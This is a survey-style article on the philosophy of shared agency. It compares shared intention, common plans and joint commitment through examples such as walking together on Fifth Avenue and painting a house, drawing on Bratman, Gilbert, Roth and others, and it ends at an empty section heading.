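# Shared Agency Without Shared Intention: Does Acting Together Require a Common Plan?

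## Acting together and acting side by side

Two people exercise shared agency when they do something together, such as singing a duet, carrying a sofa downstairs or painting a house. Philosophers call this joint action and contrast it with parallel action, in which people do the same kind of thing near one another but each on their own account. What separates the two is the central question of this topic in the philosophy of action. The topic also matters to law, economics and psychology.

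The standard example is a walk. Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, imagined Sue Jones out alone on Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak begins to walk beside her, about a foot away. His closeness does not mean they are walking together, and it may even alarm her. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, moved the walk to Fifth Avenue in New York and added a Stranger who keeps pace with two companions without bumping into them. Later writers often compare two pairs instead. In Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, one pair is taking a walk together down Fifth Avenue, while the other two are strangers who have noticed each other and keep a suitable distance. For a while an onlooker could not tell which pair was walking together, since the spacing and direction might be the same.

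Mutual adjustment does not distinguish acting together from acting side by side, because strangers also adjust to each other. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill (2016) gives the example of two sisters who ride their bicycles to school together while, some way behind them, two strangers happen to ride the same route side by side. Both pairs have to coordinate or they will crash. A common effect does not distinguish the two cases either. Suppose the members of a flash mob in a café noisily open their newspapers on a cue, and a customer who knows nothing of the mob opens hers at the same moment. The noise they all make startles the room, but she has no part in the performance.

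### What game theory already covers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes the strangers well. They are engaged in strategic interaction, in which each does what is best for him or her given what he or she expects the other to do. When these expectations are correct, the result is a Nash equilibrium, which Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, define as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal for her given the strategies of the others. For example, each stranger does best to hold a steady line down the pavement if the other does.

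Bratman considers the proposal that walking together is just this kind of equilibrium, with everyone's aims and actions out in the open. He objects that this description fits each companion paired with the Stranger as well as it fits the companions together.

Gold and Sugden raise the same difficulty using the game Hawk-Dove, in which two people want the same resource. If both offer to share it, each gets 2. If one demands all of it and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0. If both demand it, they fight and each gets −5. Suppose everyone knows that the person in Ann's position nearly always demands and the person in Bob's nearly always backs down. Bob does best to back down (0 rather than −5), and Ann does best to demand (3 rather than 2). Each acts intentionally, on a true belief about the other, and all of this is common knowledge. Yet when Ann takes everything, that is hardly something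 she and Bob do together.

Their other example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, shows the reverse. Two people fish the same waters over two seasons. If both take moderate catches, each gets 3; if both take large ones, each gets 2; if only one takes a large catch, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better with a large catch whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to overfish. Yet mutual restraint is the outcome that looks like a joint achievement, even though it is not an equilibrium.

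These examples show that best responses and true beliefs are not enough for joint action, but they don't show that people who act together must have a more cooperative motive. Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, describes a company of vain dancers, each of whom follows the choreography only because doing so wins the most attention whatever the others do. The dancers are acting strategically, yet they still seem to be performing together. A few theorists, including Chant and Ernst, have also tried to model joint action in broadly game-theoretic terms, though most think this approach needs additional elements.

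Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith, whom she would like to know better. Each now wants to go on walking beside the other, and each knows that the other does. Gilbert argues that they are still not walking together, because Sue would have no standing to rebuke Jack if he drew ahead. On her theory, that standing comes from a joint commitment. Bratman doubts that joint action always carries such rights, but he agrees with Gilbert that matching wishes and open knowledge of them are not enough for joint action.

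### Goals, intentions, plans and knowledge

Everyday speech uses "goal", "desire" and "intention" almost interchangeably. The debate depends on keeping them apart.

A *goal*, in the sense used here, is an outcome that an action aims at, not a mental state. *Collective Goals*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives the example of people who act to free Nelson Mandela. Their goal is his freedom, which is not a state of their minds.

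A *desire* is a mental state that inclines someone towards an outcome. Desires can conflict without irrationality, as when a person wants to spend the same evening at the opera and at home, knowing that they can't do both. An *intention* is more demanding. On the account that Asarnow takes from Bratman, it has three roles. It settles a question, so a person who intends to go to the opera stops debating whether to go. It rules out conflicting options, such as a dinner invitation for that night. It also raises the question of how to carry it out, so the person sets about getting a ticket.

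*Planning agents* have intentions that work in this way, persist over time, and guide further planning. *Non-planning agents* act on beliefs and desires, or on decisions about the present moment, and don't form lasting plans. Bratman accepts that not all agents are planners, and Asarnow thinks it plausible that small children and many animals are not.

The word *plan* has two uses in this literature. For Bratman, plans are things that agents have. Intentions are elements of larger plans, which are usually incomplete and which the agent fills in along the way. Salomone-Sehr uses the word for a description of how several actions are supposed to fit together for some purpose. Formally, it is a triple P = ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h represents how the actions depend on one another. A production schedule is a plan in this sense. So is the sketchy plan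 of an improvising theatre company, which specifies little more than that they will put on an improvised show. A *common plan* is a description of this kind that covers the actions of several agents, and the definition does not require any of them to know about it.

*Common knowledge* is a technical term from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Something is common knowledge among some people when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Gilbert describes it informally as the matter being completely out in the open between them. *Theory of mind* is the capacity to represent what other agents believe, want or intend. Accounts of joint action that require common knowledge of one another's intentions seem to require considerable theory of mind, which is a difficulty for those accounts if toddlers can act jointly.

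The last distinction is between two ways of reading a sentence. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia 2023) illustrates it with two examples: "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" and "The tiny leaves blocked the drain." The first is naturally read as *distributive*, meaning that each leaf fell. The second is naturally read as *collective*, because no single leaf blocked the drain. The two readings can also differ in how many events took place. If several leaves each blocked the drain, there were several blockages, but if they blocked it together, there need have been only one.

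Sentences about people have the same two readings. Gold and Sugden imagine someone who plans a trip to Edinburgh and meets an acquaintance on the train by chance. "We went to Edinburgh" is true, but only because each of them went. A collective reading is not enough for joint action, since sentences about leaves can have one and leaves do not act. In a case from Salomone-Sehr, the combined consumption of the world's heavy coffee drinkers strains the water supply where coffee grows, but the drinkers are not acting together. Butterfill and Sinigaglia therefore apply the distinction to goals as well as effects. A *collective goal* is, roughly, an outcome to which several agents' actions are directed when taken together, and not only one by one.

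### The Shared Intention Thesis

Most philosophers answer the Fifth Avenue question by saying that the companions share an intention and the strangers do not. An example from John Searle, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry, makes this answer attractive. People scattered about a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece set in the park. Only the dancers act together. Because the movements are identical, Searle concludes that the difference is internal: each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", and the people running from the rain do not.

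The inference is hasty, because the scenes also differ in something outside the runners' heads: one of them has a choreography. Still, many have found the general idea compelling. Salomone-Sehr calls the claim that every joint action involves a shared intention the *Shared Intention Thesis*, and lists among its defenders Searle, Christopher Kutz, Abraham Roth, Facundo Alonso, and Philip Pettit with David Schweikard. Psychologists have said similar things; Butterfill's handout *Joint Action* quotes Malinda Carpenter calling shared intentionality the foundation of joint action. Salomone-Sehr lists Sara Rachel Chant, Stephen Butterfill, Scott Shapiro, Katherine Ritchie and Asarnow as opponents of the thesis. Gilbert and Bratman, the two most influential figures in the field, are harder to place. Their theories largely fit the thesis, but both seem open to joint action without shared intention.

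The thesis is rather uninformative on its own, because "shared intention" is a name for whatever makes it true that "we intend" to do something. Bratman calls the appeal to shared intention only a first step, and builds it from the interlocking intentions of individuals. Searle posits a special attitude in each individual, Gilbert a joint commitment, and Gold and Sugden a kind of reasoning that starts from "What should we do?" These are rival accounts of shared intention, so an objection to one need not count against the thesis.

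The encyclopedia entry also discusses an *Intention Thesis*, which holds that each participant in a joint activity has an intention about that activity. One worry about tying joint action to intention is that people might jointly do something that nobody intends, such as wrecking an environment through many small acts of pollution. This example counts against the thesis only if the polluters act jointly, and a defender of the thesis will say that their separate acts merely add up to the damage.

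### Three requirements, and where a plan can be

Whether joint action requires a shared intention, a common plan, or a collective goal are three separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because the usual examples have all three. Friends who share an intention to paint their house have at least a rough plan for doing it, and a painted house is a collective goal of their painting. A shared intention plausibly comes with a plan, and a plan has some purpose. The dispute is over whether there can be a plan or a collective goal without a shared intention. Butterfill, for instance, counts finding a nest as a collective goal of a swarm of bees, and few people would say the swarm has a shared intention. Someone who rejects the Shared Intention Thesis can therefore still hold that joint action requires a plan or a goal.

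Salomone-Sehr suspects that plans and collective goals nearly always coincide, because a goal alone is already a very sketchy plan. The two still differ in emphasis. In a children's hand-clapping game, for example, the steps are obvious, but it is hard to name any goal beyond completing them.

The common plan may be in every participant's mind, as when the friends have agreed who paints which wall and in what colour, or only in one planner's. A choreographer can design a ballet and assign the parts to dancers who care only about their own steps, and a worker can do a job on an assembly line without caring whether the product gets finished. Such cases threaten the Shared Intention Thesis because it covers all joint action. They don't directly threaten Bratman's account, which he limits to "modest sociality", meaning small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. He includes a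 duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

The common plan may also be one that nobody has in mind. Salomone-Sehr's example is a line of passengers squeezing out of a packed New York subway car. Each speeds up or slows down to avoid collisions until they all settle on one speed. Nobody chose that speed, but anyone who now departs from it will step on somebody's heels or get stepped on. According to Salomone-Sehr, the speed is the content of a common plan, which helps explain why the passengers keep to it. Salomone-Sehr argues that each passenger's private plan to get off without a collision cannot explain why this speed persists, because the private plans would fit a whole range of speeds.

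The passengers look a lot like the strangers on Fifth Avenue. If a pace that nobody chose can be a common plan, then perhaps the strangers are avoiding a collision together, even though they are not taking a walk together. Some readers will find this harmless, while others will take it as a sign that somebody has to have the plan in mind after all.

### What an account has to get right

Salomone-Sehr proposes three tests for an account of joint action. It must distinguish joint action from cases where several people merely cause something between them, explain the common direction of the participants' actions, and rule out a common direction that arises by luck. Suppose two people pick up plastic bottles on Malibu beach on the same day. Both want a clean beach and both help to produce one, but if their efforts line up purely by coincidence, they are acting individually.

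An account must also include the clear cases of joint action, and a demanding theory may exclude some of them. Bratman mentions people who meet by accident, walk together briefly and part, and an audience that bursts into applause without a prior signal. He thinks it plausible that these can be joint actions even though the participants have no obligations to each other. A theory that excludes them needs a good reason.

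People disagree about the cases. Butterfill and Sinigaglia report that whenever they present their work, some researchers in the audience have different intuitions about almost any contrast they mention. They came to treat this disagreement as informative, since a theory cannot rely heavily on examples that do not pick out the same thing for everyone. The disagreement also raises the possibility that some of the rival theories correctly describe different things.

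*Pluralists* take that possibility seriously. Asarnow, a pluralist, doubts that any single phenomenon with clear boundaries deserves the name "shared agency", and expects to find several kinds of sophisticated social interaction, some of them specific to certain kinds of agent. Pluralists can still disagree, for example about which features a given interaction has and which model explains them. Butterfill and Sinigaglia leave open whether there is one distinction to draw or several. Salomone-Sehr prefers an "ordered pluralism", with many mechanisms but a single definition that covers them all.

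If there is only one kind of joint action, a single clear case without a shared intention refutes the Shared Intention Thesis. If there are several kinds, the thesis's defenders can fall back on the weaker claim that one important kind requires a shared intention. The debate is then about which kind the companions on Fifth Avenue exemplify and how much of social life the other kinds cover.

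## Shared intention as interlocking individual plans

Bratman's answer to the Fifth Avenue question starts with one person planning alone. On his account, an intention settles what to do, rules out conflicting options and requires the person to work out the means. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) also explains why most plans are incomplete. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. People have neither the time nor the information to work everything out in advance, so they settle the main question and trust themselves to settle the rest when necessary.

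Several norms of rationality apply to planning. A person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and she should be able to combine them into one larger consistent plan, which Bratman calls agglomeration. She should settle on the means in good time (means-end coherence), so someone who intends to fly to Boston but never buys a ticket is open to criticism. She should also not keep reopening a settled question when she has learned nothing new (stability).

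Desires are not subject to these norms, and beliefs differ from intentions too. Bratman gives the example of a socially awkward man who believes that he will offend someone at a party. This belief doesn't require him to work out how to do it, and it doesn't rule out other options. If he decides to stay at home, he only has to change his prediction, whereas if he intended to offend someone, staying at home would conflict with his plan. Bratman uses this difference between intending and expecting to distinguish companions from strangers.

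### Three jobs for a shared intention

Bratman also approaches shared intention through its functions. It coordinates the participants' actions, leads them to plan together, and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree.

*Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (Rachar 2023) illustrates all three with a pair of cases. In an ordinary market, traders buy and sell for their own purposes. They watch each other closely and react to each other, and together they produce a price, but none of them is aiming at that price. In the second case, a ring of price-fixers makes exactly the same trades in order to hold the price where it is. The price-fixers do several things the ordinary traders don't. They monitor each other and adjust to keep to the target, help a member who is struggling to carry out his part, and work out with him what to do next. If they disagree about how to hold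 the price, they negotiate, taking it for granted that they are going to hold it.

Bratman looks for a set of ordinary attitudes, each belonging to one person, that would do these three jobs as long as each person followed the norms of individual planning. He calls this approach constructivism. If it works, the step from individual planning to acting together requires neither Searle's special attitude nor Gilbert's joint commitment.

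### The conditions and the cases they exclude

Let J be the joint activity, such as walking to the park. Bratman first requires each participant to intend that they do J, not just to intend their own part while expecting the other person to do the rest. This excludes one version of the Stranger on Fifth Avenue, who would like to thwart the person beside him but sees no way of doing it. He expects that they will both keep walking down the street, and he acts on that expectation, but he doesn't intend that they do so. His plans wouldn't rule out thwarting the other walker if he found a way.

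Two people could each intend that they go for a walk, but plan to bring this about by twisting the other's arm. Each could sincerely say "we are going for a walk" in what Bratman calls the mafia sense. In another version, one of them plans to get the other to Boston in the trunk of a car. To exclude these cases, Bratman requires the intentions to *interlock*, meaning that each person intends that they do J partly by way of the other's intention that they do J. Believing that the other's intention will be effective isn't enough, because a would-be abductor too weak to use force might believe that too.

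Interlocking intentions do not rule out trickery. Suppose one person intends that the two of them go to New York, partly by way of the other's intention to go, but plans to trick the other onto the train when he means to drive. Bratman therefore requires each to intend that their subplans *mesh*, meaning that they can all be carried out together. The subplans need not mesh yet, as long as each person intends that they will. Competitive games complicate this condition, since chess players have incompatible plans about who will win, and Bratman sets such cases aside.

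People with these intentions are normally somewhat willing to help each other. A walker who intends that both of them walk has her companion's walking as part of her end, so means-end coherence puts pressure on her to help him if he needs it. Someone could have these intentions and still regard any help as too much trouble, but Bratman treats this as an attenuated case and excludes it from his central cases.

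Bratman also requires that each intention persist only if the other does. *Routledge Lecture* (Bratman 2014) distinguishes three sources of this interdependence. Each person may find the activity worth doing only with the other, as Romeo and Juliet do, they may be unable to succeed alone, like piano movers, or they may have exchanged assurances. The condition excludes people who are wrong about whether their intentions are interdependent, such as a traveller who believes that her companion would give up the joint trip if she did, when he would go on intending it whatever she wanted. Only persistence has to be interdependent, because if neither could begin to intend the trip until the other did, they might never start.

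The participants must also respond to each other's intentions and actions in ways that keep J on track. Two soldiers fighting to the death fail this condition because, although they respond closely to each other, they don't do so in order to achieve anything together. A prepackaged performance also fails it, as when two people agree on every detail of a display beforehand and then each run through a fixed routine without paying attention to the other. They may well share an intention, but they don't respond to each other as they act. Many people would still call the display a joint action, but this is not a problem for Bratman, because his conditions are not meant to mark the limits of joint action.

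Lastly, all of this must be common knowledge. This excludes two people who have each guessed what the other intends but don't realise that the other has guessed too, and so are in no position to plan J together. In his 2022 version, Bratman weakens this condition somewhat and requires only that each participant be able to find out about the other conditions from the evidence.

This is a lot to have in mind on a walk. Bratman replies that the walkers may consciously think only that they are doing this together. The rest can be implicit in their dispositions, such as a tendency to react with "oh darn it!" when one of them notices she has got in the other's way. Critics say this still requires too much of infants.

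### Painting a house when the owners disagree

Suppose Karl and Rosa each intend that they paint their house, Karl because he can't stand the present colour and Rosa because she can't stand the mildew. Bratman, who gives this example, thinks people can share an intention even if they have different reasons for it, because his conditions for sharing one concern what people intend, not why.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the condition on subplans with an example in which Karl wants to paint a house green and Rosa wants to paint it purple. If each is set on painting the whole house their own color and neither cares about fitting in with the other, they do not share an intention to paint the house. If each intends that their subplans mesh, they do share that intention, but they still have to resolve their disagreement about the color.

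The norms on Karl's own planning give him reason to settle the colour with Rosa. He intends that they paint the house by way of her intention and of subplans compatible with hers. Consistency therefore rules out quietly buying green paint. In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr discusses a similar case, in which someone who deliberately buys a colour that his partner has rejected, when others cost about the same, may undermine her sharing of the intention. Means-end coherence also requires Karl and Rosa to choose a colour before the weekend they have set aside, because they cannot paint without paint. They could, for example, choose a third colour, paint the walls green and the shutters purple, or toss a coin. They have already decided to paint, so they bargain only over options like these.

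Suppose Karl and Rosa choose grey paint. When they start work, Karl steadies Rosa's ladder and doesn't hose down a wall she has just finished, because her painting is part of what he intends. If Rosa gives up, Karl's intention lapses too, since he can't paint the upper floor alone.

Suppose Karl had gone ahead with the green. Then either he never had the intention that Bratman describes, or he was irrational by the standards of his own plans. Bratman derives norms for the pair from norms for each person in this way. When the pair's plans are inconsistent, it is normally because at least one of them has broken a norm of individual planning. Bratman, unlike Gilbert, treats whether Karl has also broken an obligation to Rosa as a separate question.

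The shared intention consists of Karl's and Rosa's attitudes and the relations between them. Bratman accepts that the pair causes the house to change colour, but he doesn't think the pair itself intends anything. A subject with intentions needs a fairly rich and coherent set of other attitudes, and two people who share little beyond a painting job don't have one together.

### Does the account presuppose sharing?

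Karl intends that "we paint the house together". If "together" already means "with a shared intention", the account is circular. Bratman replies that, in the basic cases, participants can think of J in neutral terms, which don't presuppose a shared intention. Two strangers on the same plane travel to Boston together in this neutral sense. Butterfill gives the example of a tripod's three legs, which support a flask together. Some activities, such as having a conversation, are hard to describe neutrally. For these, Bratman borrows Christopher Kutz's suggestion that people who already have an idea of sharing from simple cases can use it in their intentions about more complex ones.

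Hans Bernhard Schmid has a different version of the worry, which Butterfill discusses in his lecture notes, *Joint Action Lecture 03*. Schmid argues that when two friends intend to meet for lunch, neither needs the additional thought "I intend that we meet for lunch". One of them may think "I intend that we go to the Japanese restaurant", but only because they already share the intention to have lunch. If so, intentions of this form result from shared intention, and Bratman is wrong to treat them as part of what it consists in.

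Butterfill thinks Schmid has this backwards, because people can intend that "we" do something without having a shared intention. Two strangers on a plane happen to be standing where they block the aisle between them. Each has noticed that the other is not about to move, and each intends that the two of them block the aisle. Neither has guessed what the other intends, and each regards the other only as an object that helps block the way. The strangers do not seem to be acting together, whereas two sisters would be if they tacitly agreed to block the aisle in revenge on some drunken passengers behind them.

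The strangers are a counterexample to the simple view that joint action requires only that each person intend that they do it. Bratman's account avoids this counterexample because neither stranger intends to block the aisle by way of the other's intention, and neither knows what the other is trying to do.

Butterfill has looked for a case that meets Bratman's fuller conditions and still isn't joint action. In one candidate, which he credits to Olle Blomberg, two bitter rivals are handcuffed to the same steering wheel. Each plans to force the other at gunpoint to help drive the car over a cliff. Then they lose their guns, and each realises that the other wants the same thing, so no force is necessary. Butterfill used to think that the rivals still don't drive off the cliff together, but he is no longer sure.

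His other candidate involves a table that two players tilt to steer a ball, each along one axis only. Ayesha intends that they make the ball hit a red square, and Ahmed intends that they make it hit a blue cross. Their subplans are compatible, each relies on the other's intention, and all of this is common knowledge between them. But they don't seem to share an intention, because each treats the other's plans merely as something to exploit or work around. In a second pair, both players have the same target, but neither makes any use of that fact. Butterfill argues that this pair is no closer to sharing an intention than Ayesha and Ahmed are, although they meet the conditions Bratman set out in 1993.

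A defender of Bratman can reject the judgement about the second pair. Those players openly rely on each other's intention to hit the same target, and they adjust to each other to hit it. Perhaps they are acting together for selfish reasons, like the vain dancers who each perform only to be admired.

### Can one person settle what two people will do?

Intentions settle questions, so it seems that a person can intend only what is up to her. But whether Sue and Jack have dinner together is up to both of them. If Sue's intention settles the matter, Jack apparently has no say, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it can be an intention. David Velleman raised this problem, and Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, points out that it has more than one form. Sharing the activity seems incompatible with Sue having the power to settle what Jack does, and also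 with her merely believing that she has it.

It doesn't help to say that Sue intends only to do her own part. If her part in a walk is to keep up a certain pace, she could do that and also trip Jack up. If her part is instead "her part in our shared walk", she can intend it only if she regards Jack's contribution as settled, which was the original problem.

Prediction looks more promising. A man can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon if he has good reason to expect sun, even though the weather is not up to him. Likewise, Sue might intend that she and Jack have dinner because she can predict that Jack will intend it too.

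Roth doubts that basing an intention on a prediction of what someone will do is a way of treating them as a partner. Suppose Sue, who thinks she knows best, wants Jack to come to a protest, knowing that he cares about the cause but would never get round to going. She suggests lunch downtown and a film two hours later, correctly predicting that they will come across the protest in between and he will join in. Her intention that they join the protest rests on a sound prediction, but going to the protest is hardly something they have undertaken together.

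His main argument doesn't depend on that case. Sue can rely on Jack's intention to have dinner only if it is well founded, and it is well founded only if she is going to join in. So she has to predict her own intention before she has formed it, but if she already knows what she is going to intend, she has nothing left to decide.

Bratman's own proposal is subtler, as Roth acknowledges. Sue only has to believe that Jack will intend the dinner *if* she does, and that they will have dinner if they both intend it. Whether they will have dinner therefore stays open until she settles it, and Jack can reason in the same way. Such beliefs are reasonable because the two intentions are interdependent. Each helps to sustain the other, so each person has some control over the outcome without depriving the other of control.

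Roth thinks a difficulty remains. While Sue is making up her mind, she can't see Jack as settling the matter in the same way she is, because she would again have to predict her own intention. He says this doesn't refute Bratman. The difficulty also looks less troubling once both have formed their intentions, since Sue then knows what she intends and doesn't need to predict it.

Roth instead accepts that people can sometimes settle things for each other. For example, Sue agrees that Jack will choose where they eat on his birthday, and he decides on an Indian restaurant. Sue acts directly on his intention, much as she would act on one she had formed herself the day before, rather than weighing it as a suggestion against others. Jack's authority is limited. She can set his decision aside if the restaurant turns out to be closed or if she discovers that he ignored her interests, and she can settle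 other matters for him in turn. Prior agreement can't be the general source of this authority, because people usually reach agreements through conversation, which is itself a joint action.

Bratman's account relies only on the norms that govern each person's own intentions. If Roth is right that other people's intentions can rationally settle what a person does, Bratman's account would miss one way people come to act together.

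### "I will if you will"

Velleman's own solution is that each person intends the joint activity on condition that the other intends it too. The two intentions together settle whether they will act together, though neither intention does so alone.

Roth objects that such interdependent intentions may settle nothing. Suppose Sue has her intention to walk only if Jack has his, and he has his only if she has hers. Then she intends to walk if she intends to walk, which doesn't settle whether she will walk. Sue could instead intend that they walk if Jack intends likewise, making the condition part of what she intends. Roth argues that this gives her too easy a way out. He compares it to intending to give someone $1000 so long as one doesn't snap one's fingers in the next minute, since one can snap them and keep the money. Similarly, Sue can drop her intention, Jack will then have no reason to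 keep his, and the condition on hers will fail. If she can do this without breaking any norm, she was never committed to the walk.

Rachar agrees that the condition has to be part of what each person intends, but denies that people can carry out a conditional intention by making its condition fail. A nurse who intends to change a patient's drip if the patient is still alive tomorrow can't carry out this intention by killing the patient, which would only make it moot. People would be glad to see some intentions become moot, such as an intention to protest if there is more violence. Rachar calls these precautionary. In shared action, however, each participant hopes that the condition, a partner's willingness to join in, will be met. He therefore requires the conditional intentions to be *non-precautionary*, meaning that each person is committed to not making the condition fail.

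This can look like merely stipulating the commitment that Roth found missing. Rachar suspects that the commitment is usually there anyway, because someone who aims to do something with another person would defeat her own aim by getting rid of the other's intention.

The word "likewise" also creates a regress. Sue intends that they walk if Jack intends that they walk if Sue intends that they walk, and so on. Following Velleman, Rachar accepts that nobody can spell this out in full, but he thinks people still understand such conditions. For example, a British publisher used to forbid buyers to resell a book without imposing "a similar condition" on the next buyer, and readers could grasp what that meant. Similarly, Sue only has to see that Jack's intention mirrors her own.

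Rachar's structure does the three jobs Bratman gives shared intention, but with fewer separate conditions. If Sue tries to override Jack's plans for the walk, she shows that she intends the walk whether or not he is a willing partner, so she lacks the conditional intention on which his depends. His intention then becomes moot, and so does hers. Because she is committed to not letting that happen, she has to negotiate with him. Bratman makes the intention to mesh subplans a separate condition, whereas in Rachar's structure much of its effect follows from each intention's dependence on the other.

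### Does it have to be common knowledge?

Like Bratman, Rachar assumes that the participants' intentions are common knowledge. Blomberg argues that reductionists, who build joint action out of individual attitudes, should give up this assumption. In *Common knowledge and reductionism about shared agency* (2016), he holds that people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and can treat each other as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge. He says that two of the three arguments he examines for requiring it fail, and that the third is intuitively compelling but relies on premises unavailable to reductionists. In *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour* (2015), he argues that either common knowledge is unnecessary or reductive accounts fail to capture intentional joint action.

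Cases that favour him are easy to think of. Suppose two people are pushing a stalled car up a slope, and each knows that the other intends that they push it. One of them, however, wrongly suspects that the other is unsure whether she will help. Their intentions are not common knowledge, yet they seem to be pushing the car together.

Bratman's reason for the common knowledge condition is that people who share an intention go on to plan together, and for that they need to know about it. This is a good reason to require some knowledge of each other's intentions, but a weaker reason to require that everyone know that everyone knows, and so on. However, Bratman included the condition partly because he was looking for sufficient conditions. If the condition is unnecessary, the full set can still be sufficient, but the account covers fewer cases than it could.

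### What sufficient conditions leave open

According to Butterfill's lecture notes, Bratman originally presented his conditions as necessary and sufficient, but now claims only that they are sufficient. He wants to show that creatures who can plan, and who know enough about each other's minds, need nothing fundamentally new to act together. One set of sufficient conditions that adds nothing fundamentally new is enough to show this.

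Bratman therefore claims that people with the right interlocking plans will normally act together if those plans function properly, not that joint action requires a plan. A joint action without such plans would not refute him, and he explicitly allows that other psychological mechanisms may play the same role. Asarnow, for instance, replaces the intentions with desires.

Shared intention is more closely tied to planning than joint action is. A shared intention need not meet Bratman's particular conditions, but it must do the three jobs, one of which is to coordinate the participants' planning. Butterfill argues in *Joint Action Lecture 07* that people are unlikely to manage this without knowing about each other's plans.

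Butterfill also thinks that people can act together on plans that don't interlock. Suppose two parents are changing a nappy. One is holding the baby and the other is standing next to the clean nappies, so it is obvious who should do what. Each makes a plan for the whole job, including the other's share. Because the two plans match, the cleaning and the folding fit together, and neither parent has to think about what the other intends. Butterfill calls this *parallel planning*. Both parents have a common plan, without the intentions about intentions that Bratman describes.

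Bratman also makes the stronger claim that the capacity to plan actually underlies small-scale joint action in humans. He admits that he can't deduce this from sufficient conditions, and offers it as an inference to the best explanation. The inference therefore depends on how his account compares with its rivals. If a simpler mechanism explained the same coordination equally well, there would be less reason to think that interlocking plans produce it.

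## Joint commitment and reasoning as a group

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) offers what she considers a simpler explanation than Bratman's, replacing his list of conditions with one. On her view, people act together when each of them acts in light of a joint commitment to some goal. The drawback is that her theory treats joint commitment as a basic notion that can't be built out of the intentions of individuals.

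### How people make a joint commitment

Marta and José are walking to the bank when José stops. Marta has the standing to tell him to keep going, or to snap at him that they are nowhere near the bank. It's not obvious that a passer-by would have the same standing. For Gilbert, saying that Marta has it is the same as saying that José owes it to her to keep walking. Marta can have the standing and still be wrong to use it, since it might be kinder to ask José whether something is the matter.

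To make a joint commitment, each person must openly express readiness to be committed with the other, and this must be common knowledge between them. "Shall we walk to the bank?" and "Yes, let's" would be enough. People can also commit themselves in advance to whatever one of them decides, within limits. Once the commitment exists, they ought to carry it out together, and a mere change of mood doesn't outweigh that. This "ought" is not a moral one, because people who do wrong together can still owe each other their parts in it.

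Because Marta and José made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first. He may still be right to go, but he would be breaking the commitment for a good reason rather than ending it. Making the commitment together also gives Marta the standing to rebuke José if he stops, because she helped determine what he ought to do.

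Gilbert allows that people can act together on terms that let them leave easily. For example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along talking, on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop whenever she likes, but she might need Fred's agreement if she decides to come with him all the way to Central Park. This is how Gilbert handles the brief, accidental walks that Bratman thinks involve no obligations.

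### A goal that neither walker has

Marta and José are committed to endorsing a goal "as a body", which means acting and speaking in ways that imitate a single being with that goal. Gilbert calls this goal their collective goal. Her sense of the term is more demanding than Butterfill and Sinigaglia's, because people can have a collective goal only by being jointly committed to it.

The commitment fixes the goal and leaves most of the means open. If two people are committed to giving the spare room a single coat of paint, and one of them has just painted a wall, the other shouldn't repaint it. They still have to decide who paints what. A joint commitment therefore includes a common plan, but possibly a very sketchy one.

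The common plan also need not match what anyone personally plans. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank, but each secretly plans to make them give up, Marta by starting a quarrel halfway there and José by complaining about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman can't agree, because neither of them intends that they get there. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, traces part of the motivation for Gilbert's view to her work on group belief. A hiring committee can hold that Charlotte is the best candidate although no member personally thinks so. Gilbert thinks a group's intentions can differ from its members' intentions in the same way.

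The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that joint commitment explains nothing and only redescribes the obligations it is supposed to account for. The entry also reports a charge of circularity. Two people who openly express their readiness to each other already seem to be doing something together, and on Gilbert's theory that would take a joint commitment. She could reply that each expression is one person's own act, which the other notices. This is plausible for a nod across a room but less plausible for a conversation.

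### Commitments to a partner

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, adopts Gilbert's observation about walking partners but speaks of commitments rather than obligations. Jack has a commitment to Sue to keep a pace she can match, and she has the same kind of commitment to him. Roth calls these commitments *contralateral*.

If Sue criticises Jack for walking too fast, Roth thinks her criticism differs in kind from the same criticism by a third party. He compares Sue to someone assembling something who tells herself that a piece goes here, not there. Her correction is part of doing the job, whereas an onlooker's would not be. Sue's complaint is likewise part of the walk, but Jack could tell a third party who complained to mind their own business.

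Roth also argues that each participant is personally committed to the activity. Someone who says "We are going to Vegas by car" is being incoherent if she knows that her only companion can't drive and she has resolved not to drive either. Roth concludes that her statement expresses a commitment of her own, not merely one that belongs to the pair.

This makes Marta and José look odd, since each would say "We are walking to the bank" while planning to prevent it. Gilbert can accept that something is wrong, because on her theory a joint commitment gives each party a derived commitment to help fulfil it, and Marta's secret plan conflicts with her derived commitment. The remaining disagreement is whether this commitment is an intention. Roth thinks it is, though not an ordinary individual one, because he believes people can act directly on one another's intentions.

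Roth is also less strict about leaving. The encyclopedia entry takes from his work the idea that a participant might revise or drop the intention on her own when circumstances change. The others would then have to go along with her decision, unless they thought she had made a mistake.

Bratman accepts that walking partners usually owe each other something, but he explains this with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's general moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created. On this view, people who create no such expectations can act together without owing each other anything.

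### The dancers who owe each other nothing

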